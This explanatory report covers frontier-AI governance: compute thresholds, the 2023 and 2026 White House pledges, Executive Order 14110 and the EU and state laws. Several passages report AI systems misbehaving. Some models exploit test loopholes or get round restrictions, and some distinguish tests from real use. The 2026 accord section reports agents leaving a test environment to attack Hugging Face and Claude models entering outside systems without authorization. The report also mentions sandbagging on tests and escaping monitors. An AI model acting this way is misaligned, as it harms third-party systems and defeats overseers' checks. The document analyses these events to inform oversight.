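# Compute limits and voluntary commitments for frontier AI: what each can and cannot address

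## Background: training compute, frontier models and two ways to regulate them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given time. Governments have tried two main ways of managing the risks of such models. The first is to regulate computing power, or "compute". A law can attach duties to models built with a large amount of compute, limit how much a developer may use, or control the chips that supply it. The second is to rely on AI companies' public promises and on safety documents that the companies write and can revise themselves. Both approaches took shape in 2023. In July, leading AI companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments. In October, a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

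The word "frontier" is hard to define. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who drew on a series of expert workshops, distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. The first definition moves as models improve, so GPT-4 met it in 2023 but is far behind the cutting edge in December 2026. Under the second, the category gradually comes to include models well behind the best. Toner and Fist preferred the moving definition for regulation, and the British government also chose one. Its 2023 wording compared models with "today's most advanced models", and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the 2024 version dropped the word "today's".

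### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which is a very large collection of numbers (called parameters or weights) arranged in layers that turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random, so the output is noise until pretraining adjusts them. For pretraining, the developer gathers an immense body of text, often with images and audio, and software splits the text into tokens, each a word or piece of a word. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to *International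 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Developers track pretraining progress with a number called the loss. To calculate it, they run the model on text it has not seen before, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token, and average the results. They also use perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and a perplexity of 2, as if it faced a coin toss at every token.

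Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards good attempts and penalizes bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences between answers; for mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he adds that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

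How much each stage contributes is unsettled, and the answer matters a good deal for regulating compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki treats reinforcement learning mostly as a way to draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. On that view, pretraining determines most of what a model could ever do. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to late 2025, stress that capability gains had increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra compute when the model is used. Both accounts can be true, since latent abilities are of little use until later techniques bring them out.

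Running a trained model also takes compute, which developers call inference compute to distinguish it from training compute. A model can often give a better answer when it uses more inference compute. "Reasoning" models, for example, write out long intermediate steps before they reply. Developers also turn a model into an agent by adding software that lets it browse the web, run programs and work through a long task with little supervision. Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

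### Counting training compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, summed over all the chips and the full length of training. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

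For pretraining there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting steps. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, or four more. (Some models switch on only part of the network for each token, and then only the active parameters count.)

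Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under 10^25, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Now take 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The larger run falls just under 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 US order. To finish in twelve weeks with A100 chips running at their full rated speed, the smaller run would need about 4,000 chips and the larger one about 42,000. Real runs need more chips because no cluster keeps its chips at full speed.

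The rule gives the same result as the European Commission's calculation in an example reported by PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission puts the training compute of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its *General FAQ* describes that amount as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, which by the rule would be about 17 trillion tokens.

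Total training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. In another of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies about 490 trillion operations per second on each chip, roughly half of its theoretical maximum. Anyone who knows the type of chip, the hours and a plausible rate of use can make this estimate without knowing the model's size or training data.

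Neither route settles which stages of development count toward the compute total. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pretraining alone. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning after pretraining usually added around 1% and at most about 14%, except for one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune so often that re-measuring each time would be impractical. The AI Act's recitals instead include compute from everything done to improve the model before deployment. The choice made little difference to the total then, but it makes more now. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes heavier use of reinforcement learning and growth in inference compute within the same few months as faster gains in capability.

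Training compute has been a guide to what a model can do because a network with more parameters can hold finer patterns, and more data give it more patterns to learn. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Lower loss has tended to bring new abilities, though nobody could say beforehand which ones. Developers acted on this by using more compute, and by Heim and Koessler's figures the training compute of leading models grew about fourfold a year from 2010. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the two examples above, in about 20 months.

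The relationship between training compute and ability depends on the training method. Algorithmic progress produces better methods, which reach the same ability with less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

### Three meanings of "compute limit"

People who argue about limits on compute often have different things in mind, and an objection to one may leave the others untouched.

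A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The threshold itself doesn't ban anything, but the developer might have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft or report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as an initial filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, long before the finished model can be tested, so a regulator can use the estimate to decide which models to examine. In their scheme, tests of the model then determine which safeguards it needs.

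A compute cap is a binding limit on how much computing power a developer may use, whether for a single training run or for all of its AI research over some period. In the larger of the two worked examples, using 42 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion would raise the total to 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would then have to file reports and run tests if 10^26 FLOP were a threshold, but could not lawfully do the run if it were a cap.

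Hardware-level controls apply to chips and data centers. A government can require a license to export advanced chips, ask for a technical feature that confirms where a chip is, or make data centers keep records of large jobs. Toner and Fist discuss light versions, such as requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute and have them attest to how they plan to use it. Such controls can take effect before any training begins. They can also cover inference, since many of the same chips are used for both training and inference. They may also support a threshold or a cap by letting authorities see large runs without relying on the developer's own account. Alongside its threshold for models, the 2023 US order required owners of computing clusters above a certain speed, in operations per second, to report them.

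### Two kinds of voluntary commitment

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make. Sometimes several companies sign the same text and address it to a government, as they did at the White House in 2023 and again in 2026. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

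The other form is the company safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The Seoul promise was in large part a promise to write such documents. A company can make its own framework as specific as it likes and amend it alone, whereas a joint text has to be general enough for every signatory and no single company can change it.

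Frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which extra safeguards are due. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A company could instead define its limits as a probability of harm, as aviation regulators do. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider this method more principled, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable to base the decision on.

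Compute limits and voluntary commitments can overlap, because compute is what a rule limits and "voluntary" describes who imposes it. A legislature can require companies to have a safety framework, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law. Companies can also agree on numerical limits among themselves. Pachocki's November 2026 article proposes one, under which developers would commit not to pass a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

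### The risks at issue

Toner and Fist note that many harms from AI, including discrimination, disinformation and job losses, do not come mainly from the most advanced models. Rules for frontier models would do little about these harms. The dispute over compute limits and voluntary commitments centers on four other harms.

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which someone uses a model to break into computers, run a fraud or work toward a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The evidence is more direct in cybersecurity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backward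 from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Models can also act outside their instructions without anyone intending harm. A model may exploit a loophole in a test or get around a restriction to finish a task. The most extreme case is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes this risk harder to detect before release.

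AI research may speed up beyond what humans can oversee. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and in full recursive self-improvement they would do all of it, with no human oversight. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this effect inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This could be dangerous even without any single harmful act, because people could lose the time they need to test one generation of models before the next arrives.

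Finally, capable models may spread to actors that no rule covers, such as a foreign state, a small laboratory that has made no commitments or a criminal group. A developer cannot recall open weights once they are public, and users can remove safeguards from them more easily than from a model that runs on the company's own servers. The abilities of closed models also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who needed as few as 1,000 examples to produce a highly capable model this way. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it lets others catch up sooner.

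## What AI companies promised the White House in 2023 and in 2026

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced that seven US companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. On September 29, 2026, five of those companies and one other signed a much shorter pledge with President Trump. Between the two pledges, the federal government made parts of the 2023 promises compulsory for about a year, using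 training compute to decide which developers had to comply.

### The eight commitments of July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the commitments. Much of that text concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous or forbidden.

| Commitment | What a company undertook to do | Only for new frontier models? |
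|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models internally and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security | Yes |
| Information sharing | Join or set up a forum for shared safety standards; exchange information with companies and governments on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | No |
| Security of model weights | Give access to unreleased weights only to staff who need it, store them securely and run a program against insider threats | Yes |
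| Outside reporting of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find unsafe behavior | Yes |
| Marking AI-made content | Add a watermark or a record of origin to AI-made audio and images; build tools that recognize the company's own output | Yes |
| Public reporting | Publish each significant new model's capabilities, limits, safety tests and societal risks | Yes |
| Research on societal risks | Prioritize work on bias, discrimination and privacy | No |
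| Work on social problems | Support AI for uses such as early cancer detection, climate change and defense against cyberattacks | No |

The testing commitment is the most detailed. Companies agreed to give significant attention to whether a model lowers the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it helps find and exploit software flaws, what it can do with tools (including control of physical systems), whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates. The list included tool use three years before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

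The White House asserted in the preamble that companies have a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, but the numbered commitments contain no rule for when to hold a model back. A company could red-team a new model, discover that it made a biological weapon easier to build, and release it anyway without breaking the testing commitment. It could also leave out of its public report dangerous capabilities that it judged irresponsible to disclose.

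The watermarking commitment is more detailed. It covers audio and visual material but not text, and it exempts content that is readily distinguishable from reality, as well as the default voices of AI assistants. The watermark has to identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. These details let an outsider tell whether a company has complied. The commitments give no such detail about enforcement. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted on the day they were announced that some of them called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

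### Which models the 2023 promises covered, and for how long

A clause before the eight commitments limits those that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 among the models that a new one would have to surpass. Five of the eight commitments carry this limit, so on the day of the announcement they covered no released model.

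The clause gives no FLOP figure or other test for deciding whether one model is more powerful overall than another, so each company had to judge for itself. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the promises cover more models every year, and by now they include many cheap ones. If it means the time of each new release, they cover only a model more powerful than everything already available, and those five commitments would not apply to a company's release of the second-best model in the world. The list of named models favors the July 2023 reading, but the text doesn't settle the question.

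Specialized models fall outside the commitments on either reading. A model trained on DNA sequences might help someone design a pathogen, but it would not count as more powerful overall than GPT-4. The testing and reporting commitments also take effect only when a company releases a model to the public. A company that keeps a new frontier model for its own staff has to protect the weights, but it does not have to red-team the model or publish anything about it.

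In 2023, the companies said they intended the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text sets no end date and no procedure for withdrawing. It also doesn't specify whose regulations would count, which matters for companies that also operate under European and state law. In its preamble, the White House described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and it added that AI would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. The 2023 text therefore presents the commitments as an interim measure, but the companies themselves promised only to maintain them until regulations took effect.

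### Executive Order 14110 and its compute triggers

The administration followed up within four months, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce, within 90 days, to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model capable enough to pose a serious risk to security.

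Each company had to give the government three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

- its current and planned training of such models, including the physical and digital security around the training;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, along with whatever the company had done to improve them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Most of these subjects come from the July testing commitment.

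The order used compute to identify the developers. Until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions, reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. About 530 of Nvidia's A100 chips can perform 10^23 operations in a week at full rated speed, so the lower threshold could cover a well-funded university laboratory. It also closed the gap that the July scope clause had left for specialized biological models. Both thresholds counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching from one to the other.

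Computing clusters had a separate test. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines stood in a single data center, if a network faster than 100 gigabits per second connected them, and if together they had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. It would take about 320,000 A100s to reach that speed, or roughly 100,000 of the newer H100s. The cluster figure and the model figure fit together:

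10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

A cluster just large enough to require reporting could therefore produce a reportable model in under two weeks at full speed, or in about a month at a realistic speed. Officials could learn from the cluster reports who had the means for a very large run, including cloud companies that trained no models themselves. A developer that spread a run over several smaller data centers might avoid the cluster test, but would still have to report the model once the run's total compute passed 10^26 operations.

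The order based these reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. It also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud computing. Under these rules, US cloud providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines, and their foreign resellers would have to check customers' identities.

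Biden's 2023 order was binding, unlike the July commitments, but it covered less. It turned the promises on testing and model weights into mandatory disclosure to the government, not to the public. It did not create a licensing system for AI, require companies to run any tests, or give officials the power to stop a release because of a bad result. On watermarking, it only commissioned a study, to be followed by guidance to federal agencies.

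Executive Order 14110 was also easy to undo because Congress had passed no statute to keep its reporting duties in force. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as he later confirmed to Congress in a letter in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The July 2023 commitments could not be revoked this way, and by their own terms they remained in effect after the end of the order that had made part of them compulsory.

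### The return to voluntary review

For the next year and a half, there was no federal reporting duty and no new pledge. Then, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, and a model that performs well enough counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then choose to give the government 30 days to examine it before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Compute plays no part in determining which models are covered.

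The Congressional Research Service noted that this could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days proved too short to find the problems. Outsiders have had trouble judging these risks because the details are secret. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a review framework at the White House in early August, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

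The administration also used compulsion. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company deciding whether to volunteer for review in the summer of 2026 therefore knew that the government was willing to use compulsion in a particular case.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

By September, concern had shifted from people misusing AI models to models acting on their own. In July, many of OpenAI's agents had left their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* also mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems without authorization, and an incident at Meta. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,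 published an essay calling for slower development until safeguards could catch up. He wanted all US frontier developers to be regulated, with audits and permanent embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that they agreed, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

Two weeks later Trump invited the industry to lunch. The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord is 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Trump signed it along with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk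 for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

Most of the text describes "four layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends) during both training and deployment. These controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company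 fixes any problems they find.

The controls are supposed to detect or prevent incidents such as a model in training getting onto the internet and logging in to another company's server. If they fail, the internal team should find out why and get them repaired, the outside auditor should check whether the repair works, and the board committee should hear about it from people other than the executives who want to ship the model. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that finance and other heavily regulated industries have long used the same arrangement, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

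The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The accord sets no penalties, and no agency is in charge of it. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding".

### How the two pledges differ

In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, *New York Times* reporter David Sanger (2026) thought the accord closely echoed the pledge of three years before. He identified the same central idea in both, that companies would monitor themselves because federal rules could not keep up with the technology. The approach is the same, but the specific promises overlap less than one would expect. The accord includes no promises on watermarks, bounties for outsiders who find flaws, the security of weights or public reports about new models. It adds promises about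 board committees and an internal team to check the controls, which were not in the 2023 pledge.

In 2023 the companies promised mainly to take specific steps with individual models, such as testing them before a major release and publishing a report, while in 2026 they promised mainly to organize themselves in a certain way. The exception is the 2026 clause on hacking, which commits them to a result. If a model breaks into a stranger's server, the company has violated the clause, however the company is organized. Several signatories had already disclosed such incidents, so the clause set a standard that they had recently failed to meet.

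The accord refers to frontier models without defining them and, unlike the 2023 clause, gives no examples. Neither pledge mentions compute. The accord is shorter than the 2023 pledge but better in one respect, because its controls apply during training as well as deployment. Under the 2023 text, a company didn't have to test a model until it was ready to release it publicly, but the 2026 incidents that Infosecurity Magazine describes arose in test environments.

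Fewer companies signed the 2026 accord, though. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos came to the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both of their companies were among the original seven signatories in 2023. Of the six that did sign, only xAI was new.

The accord's wording is also weaker. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and "will" appears only where the companies promise to hold meetings. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* examines this language. It is by a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding security agreements with companies. The official wrote that a government lawyer would strike "believe"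 and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can ever show that a company has violated them.

This criticism is fair but a little too strong. Right after the sentence about codifying the steps, the signatories add that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, which is a commitment, though a vague one. The 2023 text also has soft language, such as promises to "work toward" information sharing and "prioritize" research on societal risks. But in it the companies also promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", and an outsider can check whether a report exists. Researchers have scored companies' conduct against the 2023 commitments one by one. It would be hard to do the same for "robust internal controls". The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, in comments reported by Nautilus, singled out that phrase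 because the accord neither defines it nor provides a way to measure it.

In 2023, companies agreed to have outsiders test their models, including independent experts in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In 2026, companies agreed instead to have outsiders assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Such an audit can uncover problems that a one-off test of a model would miss, but its value depends on how much the company intended its controls to cover. For example, if a company designed a monitor to raise an alarm only when a model tries to reach a government network, an auditor could correctly report that the monitor works as intended, even though the model could still break into a hospital's network.

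The accord only calls on companies to "partner with" an external auditor or evaluator, which an annual visit might satisfy. The National Law Review notes that it doesn't specify who qualifies as independent, what methods auditors should use, whether anyone outside the company can read their reports, or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. Some accounts describe a stronger commitment. Sanger wrote that the companies had agreed to let outside experts work alongside their developers and raise the alarm if something went wrong, and called this the only way the accord goes further than the Biden pledge. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his essay, and Altman had endorsed them, but the accord doesn't require them.

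### Whether anyone can enforce the accord

Supporters of the accord answer the complaint that it has no penalties by pointing to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company publicly commits to something and then doesn't do it, the FTC can treat the broken promise as a deception, as Aalok Mehta explained in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). Mehta directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and used to work on AI policy at Google. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* emphasizes this route, arguing that it gives the government enough power to punish bad actors and still lets companies adapt their methods as the technology changes.

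How well the FTC could enforce these promises depends on their wording. In a deception case, it must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. A signatory that never hired an outside auditor or never set up a board committee would struggle to defend itself. But a signatory with weak controls could reply that it considers them robust, and the FTC would have no agreed standard for contradicting it. The 2023 promises were more detailed and would make better evidence. The FTC also could not use this power against companies that promised nothing, and Cato itself raises the problem of a new frontier laboratory that has never signed. A court might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care and apply it to everyone, but that would take years of litigation.

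Unlike most critics, Cato also worries that the accord spells out what companies should do but places no limits on the government. Nobody knows whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, or whether officials might respond to a failure with something much harsher than a fine, such as the export controls that Cato says the government used on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Because the accord's promises are vague, they are hard to enforce against a company acting in bad faith and offer little protection to one that has fallen out of favor.

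Mehta also argued that companies have reasons of their own to comply, chiefly that people will use AI more if they trust it. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, published by The News International, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three-quarters of Americans thought that AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. But a company can't earn much trust from audits that nobody outside it can read. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the idea of independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. His change would keep the four layers and address their main weakness.

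David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, was satisfied with the accord as it stood. The companies were accepting responsibility for safe development, he wrote, and this was "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". An international treaty is a convenient thing to compare it with. Most of the accord's critics were asking for domestic law, which the United States could adopt without waiting for anyone. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leadership post on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in his comments to KSL, and he noted that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. Ben Buchanan, one of the people who wrote the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough and had issued the executive order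 for that reason. (Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies.)

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start". The accord omits most of what he had asked for two weeks earlier. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, noticed that it contains nothing about slowing down. It sets no limit on compute or capability, and no condition that a company must meet before it trains a larger model. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all publicly backed a slower pace that month, and a voluntary text would have been the easiest place to commit to one.

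The FTC opened an investigation of several leading AI companies in the weeks after the signing. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the inquiry covers possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and it follows the summer's security breaches. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of a new White House task force on how existing liability law might apply to AI companies. He and Trump have both promised to enforce existing laws strictly, and Ferguson has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for new rules that would keep out competitors.

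## Compute thresholds as a trigger for legal duties

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the United States lost its only federal compute threshold. The European Union had already put a compute threshold into a statute, which no single official can revoke, and California and New York have since done the same. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. In all three, the threshold helps determine which models and companies the law covers. A company's duties then depend on other provisions and, to a surprising extent, on what the company itself has written.

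### Why lawmakers count compute

A law on dangerous AI models has to identify them before anyone knows how dangerous they are. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, makes much the same case. Both rely on scaling laws, which link more compute to lower loss and, less reliably, to greater ability. Other measures track ability more closely, but they are harder to use in a law.

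One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so a law can require strong security for the weights from the first day. A requirement triggered by tests of the finished model would come too late, since someone could already have stolen the weights.

Outsiders can also check the compute figure, since cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can work out a customer's total from their own records. Checking a company's safety tests takes much more access, which developers have been reluctant to give. There is also no standard way to run the tests, so two competent teams may disagree about the same model.

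Compute is also hard to fake. If a law applied only to models that scored well on a particular test, a developer could train its model to do badly on that test without weakening its other abilities. But a developer that cuts its training compute, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. Better methods do allow the same ability with less compute, and Heim and Koessler classify this as ordinary progress, not evasion. They are right that the motive is different, but the regulator still faces the same problem of a capable model below the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that companies may account for their compute creatively, for instance by outsourcing part of the work.

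Finally, a compute threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Few universities or start-ups could pay that. But this protection weakens over time because the compute a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $35 million two years later, and the law would cover developers with half the budget.

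### A first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", and they do not think a compute figure can show whether a model is safe. In their account, compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to ability, and ability to risk. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP even though loss had been falling smoothly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

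The burden of a legal duty should match how well its trigger measures risk. A crude measure such as compute should trigger only duties that cost little if the model turns out to be harmless, such as notifying a regulator and running tests. The test results, which are better evidence of the risk, can then justify expensive safeguards. A law may require a few precautions based on compute alone, especially security for the weights, as long as the developer can drop them after showing that they are unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

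Other areas of law already use thresholds to decide when a risk assessment is needed. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then does a full risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates for society. Officials use this threshold to decide which platforms to examine, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous when it reaches 45 million users.

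This arrangement handles false alarms well, because a harmless model above the threshold can pass its tests and shed most of its obligations. It does much less about misses, because the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no duty to test it, so the later stages cannot correct the mistake. A lower threshold misses fewer models but brings in more that need no attention. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, to allow for future improvements in what developers do after pretraining. They also describe three possible positions, which in 2024 were above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 operations), at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26) and below it (10^24 to 10^25). Biden's order used the highest position, and the EU chose the middle one.

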